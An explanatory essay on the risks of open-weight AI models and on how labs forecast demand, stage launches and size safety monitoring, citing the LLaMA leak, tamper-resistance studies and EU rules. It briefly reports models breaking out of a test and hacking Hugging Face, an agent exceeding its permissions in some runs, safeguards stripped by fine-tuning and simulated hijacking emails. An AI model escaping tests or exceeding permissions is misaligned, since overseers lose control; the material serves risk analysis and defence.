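Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open models need so much computing power that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Smaller models need much less, and once one person has removed a model's safeguards, many others can download the modified version.

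### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on February 24, 2023. According to *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta would grant access case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. To prevent misuse, Meta licensed the models only for noncommercial research.

On March 3, a week later, someone posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Torrents let people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so there was no central server to shut down. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* reports that Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked files with Meta's official version and found that they matched. Meta would not discuss the leak's origin but said some people had tried to get around its approval process.

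LLaMA was not a finished chatbot, and setting it up took technical skill. Most people didn't own the hardware to run the largest version, which had 65 billion weights. But the version with 13 billion weights ran on a single professional GPU, which anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour. Meta reported that this smaller version beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on many tests.

Meta had relied on choosing its users carefully, but a single untrustworthy recipient could leak the weights. If each approved researcher had a one in 1,000 chance of passing them on, there would have been a 63 percent chance of at least one leak among 1,000 researchers. Meta has not disclosed how many people it had approved by March 3.

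Demand also seems to have exceeded Meta's expectations. In July 2023, Meta reported more than 100,000 requests for access and said it was "blown away". That is about 700 a day since the announcement. If each request took ten minutes to check, the work would have occupied about 15 people full-time, seven days a week. Many of the requests probably came after the leak, when refusing someone access no longer kept them from getting the model.

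Meta tried to limit the spread. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported takedown requests within days, and the head of Hugging Face warned users not to upload the weights. On March 20, Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, about a project called llama-dl. Because Meta alleged that most copies of the project also infringed its rights, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the project's network. The notice did not remove the torrent or the copies people already had.

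Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on June 6, 2023, that the company should have known LLaMA would spread widely and that the model had few built-in protections (US Senate, 2023). LLaMA would write a note from someone posing as a person's son to ask for money, a request ChatGPT refused. The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, whether it had considered offering the model only through an API, and how it was tracking misuse, including fraud and spam on its own platforms.

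They asked for answers by June 15, but Meta does not appear to have published a formal reply. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, which reported that he had reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science at a staff meeting. Meta then became more open, releasing Llama 2 for commercial use on July 18. Internal and external testers had first tried to provoke harmful answers from the model, according to Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023).

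The senators offered little evidence of serious harm from the leak. They mentioned people using LLaMA to write dating profiles and automate conversations on Tinder. They also cited Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built on LLaMA and soon took offline after it gave false and troubling answers. Stanford could do this because it hosted the chatbot, whereas Meta could no longer withdraw the leaked copies of LLaMA.

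Days after the leak, the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that there seemed to be no documented cases of the predicted wave of malicious use of language models. This was a fair criticism of alarming forecasts, but a lack of documented cases is weaker evidence against misuse for a leaked model than for a hosted one. Nobody was recording what people did with LLaMA, so a fraudster could have used it for months without anyone documenting it.

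### Stable Diffusion and DeepSeek R1

A developer that releases weights deliberately gives up the same controls as one whose weights leak, but it can prepare. It can test the model on the assumption that criminals will have it, train it to refuse dangerous requests, and exclude unwanted training data. Before LLaMA leaked, Meta had prepared it for researchers. Even after a deliberate release, far more people may use the model than the developer expected, or they may use it in unexpected ways.

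Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. OpenAI then offered its rival, DALL·E 2, only as a hosted service, while Stable Diffusion could run on a good gaming computer. According to The Verge, Stable Diffusion led to countless new applications and to more good and bad uses of AI art. The senators noted in their letter that people had used it to make violent pictures and fake pornography of real people.

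According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, modified open image models have since become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This is much stronger evidence of harm than anything the senators reported about LLaMA, partly because investigators can find the images but can seldom tell which model wrote a fraudulent letter. OpenAI's checks on ChatGPT's image generator can't prevent misuse of a generator running on someone's own computer.

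DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, both as downloadable weights and through its website and app. The app quickly became one of the most popular in the world, and DeepSeek temporarily limited new sign-ups, blaming large-scale malicious attacks. As with ChatGPT's early surges, outsiders couldn't tell how much of the traffic came from attackers rather than ordinary users.

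The sign-up limit could slow the growth of DeepSeek's own service but not the use of R1 elsewhere. People the app turned away could look for another company that hosted the model or download one of the smaller versions. A user banned for abuse would have had the same options. Even perfect monitoring of a hosted service may therefore prevent little misuse of a model whose weights are public.

DeepSeek's hosted service also had a data security failure. The security company Wiz took only minutes to find a DeepSeek database that was open to anyone on the internet without a password, Fortune (2025) reported. It contained chat histories, secret keys and operational details. There is no public evidence that the surge caused this failure or that the failure disrupted any misuse checks, but it shows that usage records can expose users if the company protects them badly. People who ran R1 on their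 own computers were not in that database.

### What download counts measure

Developers of open models have no usage records, so they often cite downloads. *Open Technical Problems* reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. The number of users could be much lower or higher than that.

Software often downloads a model automatically. If a company starts 100 servers every day and each one downloads a new copy, that adds 3,000 downloads a month but no new users. A hosting company may download the model once and offer it to a million people. Copies that people share by torrent or hard drive don't appear in the download count, and some people download a model and never run it.

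*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the open-model ecosystem, used Hugging Face's internal download records going back to June 2020, with duplicates removed, because the public figures are less precise. Removing duplicates helps with repeated downloads, but even a perfect count would not show how people used the model. A safety team at a hosting company can look at a sample of requests, while a developer that sees only that downloads have tripled can't tell whether the new users are teaching classes or running scams.

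### Takedowns, licences and outside monitoring

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released an open model called WizardLM 2 and withdrew it a few hours later because they had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic answers. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people downloaded the model before it was withdrawn and then uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft acted much faster than most companies do in an emergency, and its response time would have been excellent for a hosted model, but withdrawing the model did not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

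Removing a leaked model completely is close to impossible once many people have a copy. Suppose 1,000 people have one, and each has a 99 percent chance of deleting it when asked. The chance that every copy is deleted is about one in 23,000, and anyone who keeps a copy can upload the model again.

Takedowns still do some good. Someone who would have downloaded a model out of curiosity may give up if it is missing from the usual sites, and a company will hesitate to build a product on files it can't obtain legally. Hosting sites can also remove versions that people have modified for a criminal purpose. But people with a strong reason to want the model are the most likely to keep looking, and they include the ones the developer worries about most.

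Licences have a similar bias. Llama 2's rules prohibit using it for illegal purposes or to harass, mislead or defraud people. To download it from Hugging Face, users have to share their contact details and accept Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*. Meta may learn from this who requested a copy, but not what they do with it or whom they give it to. Someone willing to commit fraud will probably also be willing to breach a licence. Licences work better against established companies, which have assets to lose in court. These include hosting companies, so a licence could in principle require them to monitor their customers.

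Another option is to monitor for harm instead of use. Banks can detect fraudulent payments, email providers can detect spam, and child-protection hotlines can find abuse images, whichever model the abuser used. This still works after a leak, even if nobody knows the model has leaked. But it comes late, often after someone has become a victim, and it doesn't work for harms that leave few traces until they are catastrophic, such as work on a biological weapon. Users can also remove any label or watermark, which makes it hard to trace a text or picture to a particular model. A developer may never find out that its model was involved.

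### Safeguards built in during training

The remaining option is to make the model itself resist misuse. Most models learn late in training to refuse dangerous requests. The knowledge needed to answer them usually remains in the weights, and people can often remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on new examples).

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models, five of which had extra defences meant to preserve their refusals, against nine kinds of modification. It scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful answers, and counted only modifications that left general abilities largely intact. For every model, at least one modification raised the score above 0.74. Each modification was tried with many settings, and only the worst result was reported. This is harsh but fair, because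 someone with a downloaded model can also try as often as they like.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models by filtering their training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One model got the full data. For the others, software first searched every document for terms associated with biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8 to 9 percent of the total. A milder version used a classifier to check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The filtering needed less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

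The researchers then tested the models' knowledge with questions about virology and related subjects, which served as harmless proxies for dangerous knowledge. They had to clean up the test first, because a model could get 46 percent of the questions right by always choosing the longest answer. On one version of the cleaned-up test, the filtered models did no better than guessing. They showed no loss of general ability.

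To see whether this ignorance would last, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted learning it, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on harmless text did not affect the filtered models, but it quickly weakened a safeguard that the researchers had added after training. This matters for popular models because thousands of businesses may adapt one to their own needs and unintentionally weaken such a safeguard.

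A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied with a question, and none of the defences in the study withstood the strongest combined attack. Filtering also seems to work for precise scientific knowledge but not for general tendencies such as writing insults, so it would have done little to prevent a failure like Tay's. The models in the study were small and weak by current standards. *Open Technical Problems* cites a test in which filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, and suggests that the details of how a company filters may matter a great deal.

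O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very many. Their longest attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They think collecting good data would be the bigger obstacle, since the dataset and test they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. That cost might deter an individual, but with a popular model, only one person has to pay it before sharing the result with everyone else.

Later work is less encouraging. *DETER* (2026) compared filtering with a method that actively suppresses a subject during training, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous field. Among its largest models, which had about a billion weights, a filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical text to learn to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. A model trained with suppression needed 2.09 million, about 21 times as many but still only 0.01 percent of the text used in its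 original training. These numbers look far worse than those in *Deep Ignorance*, although the two studies measured different things, and a model that predicts medical text well can't necessarily answer an expert's questions.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions why the *Deep Ignorance* models resisted tampering. It shows that how quickly a model relearns a subject can change even when nobody removes data or alters the model's answers. The resistance may therefore depend partly on which attacks O'Brien and colleagues used. Filtering still appears to be the most durable safeguard for scientific knowledge, and it takes little compute, but these experiments don't justify releasing a model that would be dangerous if the filter failed.

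### The argument from added risk

Defenders of open models say a model should be judged by how much more harm criminals could do with it than with the search engines, hosted chatbots and open models they already have. They think it is misleading to ask whether criminals could misuse a model, because criminals can misuse almost anything. If the model would add little harm, they argue, keeping its weights secret denies the public the benefits of openness and protects almost nobody.

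Christopher Manning, then director of the Stanford AI Lab, applied this argument to LLaMA. He told VentureBeat that the model was smaller and less capable than the best closed models and not dramatically bigger than existing open ones, the largest of which he put at 20 billion weights. He also cited Falcon, a newer open model from the United Arab Emirates that he considered better, and concluded that LLaMA's release had made little difference. Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped build a widely used anti-spam system, added that spammers had cheaper ways to write their messages.

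Manning's comparison with the older models is the stronger part of his case. Falcon came out after the leak, so it shows only that people would have had something similar within about three months, not that LLaMA added nothing in March 2023.

The argument is more convincing when someone has measured the difference. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, so by the standard of added risk, gpt-oss-120b gave people little that they could not already download.

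The same reasoning can justify a long series of releases that together add a lot of danger. If each new open model is 2 percent more dangerous than the best one before it, each developer can truthfully say that it added almost nothing, but after 35 releases the danger has doubled. To avoid this, a company could compare its model with what was available a year or two earlier as well as with last month's best.

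Openness also has benefits. Some research on how models work requires direct access to the weights, and R1 let independent safety researchers study a model close to the best available. Tse and colleagues add that hospitals and other organisations can keep sensitive data on site, that people can adapt models to languages that large companies neglect, and that fewer decisions about AI are left to a few firms. Defenders against hacking can run the models without depending on a supplier. Even the senators who criticised Meta agreed that open models can help researchers find and fix vulnerabilities.

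In July 2026, dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed later and that Anthropic did not sign. Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia, for instance, sells the chips used to run such models. The letter came days after news that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Critics worried about what would happen when open models, which anyone can strip of their safeguards, became equally capable.

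*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. This suggests that keeping one model closed delays the danger by only a few months, but software companies could use those months to find and fix the weaknesses that such a model would exploit.

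The main objection to relying on estimates of added risk is that they may be wrong, and a developer can't recall released weights when a better estimate arrives. A company that keeps a model closed can still open it later. Suppose a model would be useful to criminals for two years after its release, and researchers discover a serious danger after two months. The public would be exposed for the full two years if the weights were open, but for only two months if the company hosted the model and withdrew it on learning of the danger.

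If an equally dangerous open model would have appeared after eight months anyway, the release is responsible for only those eight months, which is still four times as long as with a hosted model. Irreversibility therefore matters most when a model is well ahead of every other open model. Withdrawing a model that only matches the others would achieve little, even if it were possible. But the other open model appears only if its developer decides to release it. If every developer expects a rival to release one soon and therefore treats its own release as harmless, their releases can make that expectation come true.

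Estimates can change after a release. *Deep Ignorance* appeared in August 2025, and the paper that questioned the reasons for its results followed 14 months later. O'Brien and colleagues had deliberately released only models that were less capable than other open ones, so the new findings put nobody in danger. If a company had relied on the same method to release a far more capable model, it could not have recalled the weights when the second paper appeared.

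## How labs forecast demand and pace a launch

A company that hosts its model, unlike one that has released the weights, can decide how quickly to give people access. It can forecast demand and prepare for it, or expand access gradually and adjust as it learns. AI companies do both, partly because their forecasts have often been far too low.

### What goes into a forecast

Earlier launches are the obvious starting point for forecasting demand, though relying on them has misled OpenAI more than once. It prepared for ChatGPT Images by looking at DALL·E 3, which had caused a much smaller surge. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, after almost three years of running ChatGPT, API traffic doubled in 48 hours and Altman said, "We're out of GPUs", according to Futurism.

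Usage records also understate demand when a company has been short of hardware, because they include only the people it managed to serve. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), reported that the company's computing capacity grew 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025, while its annualised revenue grew about tenfold. She believes that more computing power would have brought in customers faster. If she is right, a forecast that extends OpenAI's past usage will be too low as soon as the shortage ends. But revenue growth may also explain some of the growth in capacity, since a company with more revenue can buy more computers.

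A waitlist includes people the company has not served yet, but joining one takes only a few seconds, so it measures curiosity better than use. Millions of people joined the waitlist for Bing Chat, but Microsoft could not predict from those signups that some users would have two-hour conversations with it.

Small trials show how much each person uses a product. Suppose 10,000 invited users send 20 messages a day each, and classifiers flag 0.5 percent of the messages. If the company expects a million users, it should prepare for 100,000 flags a day, which would take 500 reviewers reading 200 each. But the trial can't show whether one million or ten million people will come. People who accept an invitation may also be more eager or better behaved than those who arrive later.

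Engineers also run load tests, sending artificial traffic to find out how much the system can handle. The tests show what will break first, though they don't predict demand. A load test of the servers may miss the monitoring. Ten million copies of a question about the capital of France would keep the GPUs busy without sending any flags to a reviewer. To test the whole chain, the artificial traffic has to include messages that classifiers will flag, and somebody has to check how long the flags wait for review.

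### Why the first week can't reveal the ceiling

Once a product is public, the company can watch it grow, but early growth says little about where it will stop. A common model of adoption is the logistic curve:

> Users on day *t* = *K* ÷ (1 + (*K*/*N* − 1) × e^(−*rt*))

Here *N* is the number of users at the start, *r* is the initial growth rate and *K* is the ceiling. While the service is small, it grows at a nearly constant rate. Growth slows as the number of users approaches the ceiling, because fewer people are left to join.

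Imagine two services that both start with 10,000 users and initially grow by about 65 percent a day (*r* = 0.5). One will level off at ten million users and the other at 100 million:

| Day | Ceiling of 10 million | Ceiling of 100 million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44,700 | 44,800 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 321,000 | 330,000 | 1.0 |
| 14 | 5.2 million | 9.9 million | 1.9 |
| 21 | 9.7 million | 78.4 million | 8.1 |
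| 28 | 10.0 million | 99.2 million | 9.9 |

After a week, the two services differ by less than 3 percent, a gap that a weekend or one celebrity's post could easily hide. The formula doesn't help the company at this stage, because a wide range of ceilings fits the data about equally well. ChatGPT's first million users were as consistent with an eventual audience of ten million as with one of several hundred million.

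The gap reaches 10 percent after about nine and a half days and is clear by day 14. But by then the smaller service has 16 times as many users as it had a week earlier, and the larger one has 30 times as many. If training a reviewer takes a month or more, the company learns how many reviewers it needs well after it should have started training them.

Real launches are also less regular than this. A product may spread in one country after another, as ChatGPT did when people in Japan discovered it on its first night, and each new country can restart the growth. Or it may be a fad, leaving the company with hundreds of new employees just as users lose interest.

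### Anthropic's plan for 2026

Established companies can underestimate demand by a smaller margin and still run short of capacity. VentureBeat reported that Amodei told a developer conference on May 6, 2026, that Anthropic had tried to plan for tenfold growth a year, "and yet we saw 80x". He was referring to annualised growth in revenue and usage in the first quarter.

Planning for tenfold growth was sensible, because Anthropic's run rate (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had risen from $87 million in January 2024 to $1 billion that December and about $9 billion at the end of 2025.

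An annualised figure assumes that the whole year will go like the quarter. Because growth compounds, four quarters like this one would multiply usage by 80, so the growth in a single quarter is the fourth root:

> Actual growth in the quarter: 80^(1/4) ≈ 3.0
>
> Planned growth in the quarter: 10^(1/4) ≈ 1.8
>
> Usage compared with the plan: 3.0 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 1.7

The revenue figures fit this. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion in December, $19 billion in March and $30 billion in April, so it more than tripled in four months. OpenAI has argued internally that the $30 billion is about $8 billion too high because of how Anthropic counts sales through Amazon and Google. If Anthropic counted those sales the same way in December, the growth rate would change little.

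Some coverage made the miss look much bigger than it was. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, omits that the figure is annualised, although the article includes this. A chart caption in VentureBeat put growth at eight times the company's forecasts. That would be true only if the same pace had continued for a full year, bringing Anthropic's run rate to $720 billion.

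Anthropic's plan assumed tenfold yearly growth, which would have tripled demand by late June. Demand tripled about 12 weeks earlier than that. Anthropic couldn't bring its computing power forward to match, and most of the capacity it had ordered from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia was not due until late 2026 or early 2027. If it had built exactly the capacity it planned, it could have served only about 60 percent of the actual usage.

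Anthropic's customers faced stricter usage limits and unreliable service at busy times. The company then rented all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, built by Musk's xAI. It doubled the five-hour usage limits for Claude Code, its programming tool, on most paid plans. Some complaints that spring were unrelated to the shortage. Anthropic traced several weeks of poor performance in Claude Code to three bugs that its own tests had missed.

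These facts are all about revenue and hardware, so the effect on monitoring can only be inferred. If Anthropic had also hired reviewers according to plan, and flags had risen in line with usage, about 40 percent of each day's flags would have gone unread by the end of March.

### The risk of buying too much

Amodei had explained in February why he would accept a shortage. It takes one to two years to build or reserve a data centre, so Anthropic has to order computing power long before it knows what its revenue will be. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) describes an interview in which he said that if the company bought enough computing power for $1 trillion in yearly revenue, nothing could save it from bankruptcy even if revenue came to $800 billion.

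Errors in a growth forecast compound quickly. If a company expects to grow tenfold each year for two years but grows only fivefold each year, it ends up with a quarter of the revenue it planned for. Friar says OpenAI commits money in stages as demand appears and writes flexibility into its contracts, but she still expects usage to exceed capacity at times.

Shops face the same problem when they order newspapers that nobody will buy tomorrow. The standard solution, often called the newsvendor rule, compares the cost of having one unit too few with the cost of having one too many. An extra unit saves the shortage cost if demand turns out to be high enough to use it, and wastes the surplus cost if not. It is worth adding units until the two expected costs are equal, which gives:

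> Probability that capacity covers demand = shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + surplus cost)

If a surplus of capacity costs as much as a shortage, a company should have enough to meet demand in half of all years. If a surplus costs three times as much, the company should have enough in only one year out of four. By this rule, Anthropic's shortage in 2026 doesn't prove that it planned badly.

Colossus 1 suggests that a surplus may be less ruinous than Amodei feared. VentureBeat reports that the data centre had room because Grok's audience never grew large enough to fill it, so xAI had overestimated demand. One analyst told Quiroz-Gutierrez that renting it to Anthropic could bring in $3 billion to $4 billion a year. But spare GPUs are valuable only while other companies are short of them, and in a general slump every company would have a surplus at once.

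### Counting unmonitored harm

The same rule applies to reviewers. In the earlier hypothetical service, classifiers flag about 6,000 messages a day, and 30 reviewers each read 200. If a reviewer costs $400 a day, unused capacity costs $2 per flag. Suppose 6,000 is the median forecast, and the actual number has about a two-thirds chance of falling between 2,000 and 18,000 (a lognormal distribution).

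If the company counts only its own losses from an unread flag, such as complaints and bad publicity, these might also average $2. It should then hire for the middle forecast. But if 15 percent of flags are correct and each correct flag that nobody reads leads to $120 of harm, mostly to other people, an unread flag costs $18 on average. The answer changes a great deal:

| What an unread flag costs | Chance that capacity should be enough | Flags a day to prepare for | Reviewers |
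|---|---|---|---|
| $2 (the company's own losses) | 50% | 6,000 | 30 |
| $18 (including harm to others) | 90% | 24,500 | 123 |
| $198 (more serious harm) | 99% | 77,300 | 387 |

At $18, the company should hire four times as many reviewers as its middle forecast requires. The 93 extra people would cost about $14 million a year and would often have no flags to read. They could use that time to read random samples of unflagged messages and find out what the classifiers miss.

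Amodei's argument about bankruptcy doesn't apply well to monitoring capacity, because reviewers cost far less than data centres and a company can add or release them within months. If there are too few reviewers, people outside the company may be defrauded or threatened, whereas a shortage of GPUs loses the company sales. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to buy too little monitoring.

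The rule assumes that every unread flag has the same cost and that the company knows how uncertain its forecast is, but in the first week of a launch the company has little idea. It also works poorly for rare catastrophes, for which blocking unchecked requests makes more sense than putting a price on them.

A company can also stop admitting new users when its reviewers are full. It then loses revenue during a shortage, but its reviewers still read the flags, so it has less need of an accurate forecast.

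### Opening GPT-6 Astra and Dots in stages

Staged access means opening a release to one group of users after another instead of to everyone at once. Before admitting the next group, the company can measure how much people use the product and how many flags they cause.

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to its own staff first. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes restricted internal use before more employees could use Astra models to write code. Monitoring could alert people, who could stop a task, and this experience shaped the system OpenAI later used for customers.

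On September 3, 2026, OpenAI opened Astra to selected organisations and promised it to all paying ChatGPT users in the following days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Subscribers who were used to getting new models on the first day complained. Altman apologised and said he hoped people could use Astra over the weekend but couldn't promise it. By Monday, September 7, all paying customers had access, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. OpenAI also reset subscribers' usage limits as compensation.

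This stage lasted about four days. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that it was meant to let businesses deal with vulnerabilities before the model spread. Astra can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, so it makes sense to give defenders a head start. But four days is very little time to find a flaw, fix it and get customers to install the fix.

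OpenAI imposed a more lasting restriction on Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. Under the plan in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a small group of testers would get them first, then defenders in an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Ordinary subscribers got the model with safeguards that refuse or stop such work. OpenAI admitted that this would also prevent some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

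Anthropic separates users in a similar way. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. According to its announcement, the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. If demand surges, most new users will presumably use Fable. The number of Mythos users can grow only as fast as Anthropic approves them, so monitoring them is much easier to plan. But approvals can also create a backlog, as Meta's 100,000 requests for LLaMA suggest.

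OpenAI's Dots, launched on September 29, are personal agents that keep working on a user's tasks between conversations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), Dots went first to adults on the paid Pro and Business Premium plans, but Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait. Large organisations could try a beta version that was off by default.

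Pro costs at least $100 a month. In November, OpenAI also tested Dots with some Plus subscribers (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). On December 2, it opened Dots to all Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*), and to the European countries it had left out (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

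In *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), Altman said the launch was so limited because Dots need a lot of computing power and because a small launch would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. OpenAI attributed the wider opening in December to its models becoming more efficient. That explanation concerns load and does not address whether the first two months had shown Dots to be safe.

### Does staging limit harm or only load?

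Releasing a product in stages almost always limits load, as long as the company can stop between stages. In July 2025, OpenAI planned to give its ChatGPT agent to Pro, Plus and Team users at about the same time. Pro users were so keen on it that the company made Plus and Team users wait about a week, according to BGR's *New ChatGPT Agent AI Is Now Available To Plus Users Worldwide*.

A staged release limits harm only if the company finds problems during the early stages and fixes them before going further. Otherwise it just delays the harm. Suppose a product will eventually have ten million daily users and has a fault that causes one serious incident per day for every 100,000 daily users. If the company opens it to everyone, there will be 400 incidents in the first four days, compared with about four if it opens it to 1 percent.

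There is a 98 percent chance of at least one incident in the small group. But if monitoring and complaints together reveal only one incident in ten, the company has just a 33 percent chance of learning about the fault before it lets in everyone else, after which there are 100 incidents a day. A 30-day stage would raise the chance of noticing to 95 percent, but about 30 incidents would happen during it. Stages therefore need to be long enough for the monitoring to detect a fault, and weaker monitoring requires longer stages.

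Many rollout stages are too short to show whether safety review is keeping up. In October 2026, OpenAI began giving paying users a version of GPT-6 that can answer with charts and interactive tools, and free users started getting it the next day. A lab can notice overloaded servers within a day, but that is too soon to see that flags have begun to wait a week for review.

The nine weeks between the launch of Dots and their release to Plus users were more useful, because some problems with agents develop slowly. In one of OpenAI's tests, a Dot had to do a series of tasks while staying within the permissions for each. Graders found that it had moderately exceeded its permissions in 8.6 percent of runs with five other tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7 percent of runs with ten. None of the violations were severe, and most people would probably not mind them much, but real users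 will give their Dots hundreds of tasks.

OpenAI also tested whether malicious emails could hijack a Dot, and none of 16,600 simulated attacks succeeded. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as about 180 per million. The real uncertainty is greater, because the emails came in only 100 batches and human attackers may try methods the simulation didn't include. A limited launch exposes fewer people while OpenAI learns how well the defenses hold up against real attacks.

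Who gets access first matters as much as how many people do. Security organisations that OpenAI has vetted are unlikely to commit crimes with Astra, and fraudsters may be reluctant to pay $100 a month when they expect a ban. Starting with vetted organisations and $100-a-month subscribers keeps early harm low and reveals accidents and bugs, but it reveals much less about deliberate abuse, which may arrive all at once when access becomes cheap. A random sample of ordinary users would test the monitoring better, but it would put more people at risk in the meantime.

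A company could do both by starting with trusted users, then admitting a random 1 percent of everyone else, and continuing only after reviewers had cleared that group's flags. It would also have to check for differences between the groups. If free accounts cause five times as many flags per message as Pro accounts, a forecast based on Pro users will leave the review team with a fifth of the people it needs.

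More demanding checks make this harder. OpenAI checks Astra's tool use, for instance, and the amount of checking grows with every task customers give the model. For Dots, the most urgent alerts go to the security team. If one task in a million triggered such an alert, a service handling 50 million tasks a day would send the team 50 alerts a day. OpenAI expects to assign these priorities better over time, which suggests that some alerts are now ranked too high or too low.

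Customers and competitors push companies to shorten the stages. Altman had to apologise for a four-day delay, and OpenAI had promised wide access within days in its announcement, before it could know what the first users would do. A company that wants to be free to stop should avoid announcing a date for the next stage.

### Capability thresholds and user thresholds

AI companies' own rules depend mostly on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently minimise the risks of a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability before deploying it. At the "Critical" level, which Astra reached for cybersecurity, the framework also requires safeguards during development. Neither requirement depends on the number of users or on how many flags the staff can read. The frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI published in 2025 were also based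 mainly on dangerous capabilities and safety test results.

Popularity could still matter when a company applies such a rule. If one of its safeguards was human review and heavy use had put the reviewers two months behind, the company could hardly call the risk sufficiently minimised. But this is a matter of judgement. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends which safeguards are enough, senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

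A commitment tied to popularity could be much more specific. A company could promise to stop admitting new users whenever an urgent flag has waited more than a day, or to test its monitoring at five times the forecast traffic before each launch. Outsiders could check the first promise if the company published its waiting times. Such commitments would also cover a model with no dangerous scientific abilities, like an image generator that undresses people in photos.

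EU law bases some safety duties on audience size. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can designate an online platform or search engine as "very large" if it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The company must then assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, and pay for independent audits. Very large platforms must also report how many content moderators they have for each official EU language. The law doesn't set a minimum, but regulators can see from the reports whether a language with millions of speakers has only a few moderators.

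ChatGPT doesn't fit neatly into these categories, because private conversations with a chatbot are neither a social network nor simply web search. Its search feature comes closest, and OpenAI reported that it averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold of 45 million. But the extra duties apply only after the Commission makes a formal decision.

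The process is slow compared with a viral launch. The law uses a six-month average of user numbers, and the duties normally begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. If a new service gained 90 million EU users in its first month and kept them, its six-month average would reach 45 million after about three months. Even if the Commission notified the company that same day, the duties would begin seven months after the launch, whereas ChatGPT's monitoring tool was failing within the first few months.

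The EU's AI Act gives reach a smaller role. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a less powerful model based on several criteria, including its number of registered users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it. A popular API could pass that number within days, but this is only one criterion, and the Commission would still have to decide whether to designate the model.
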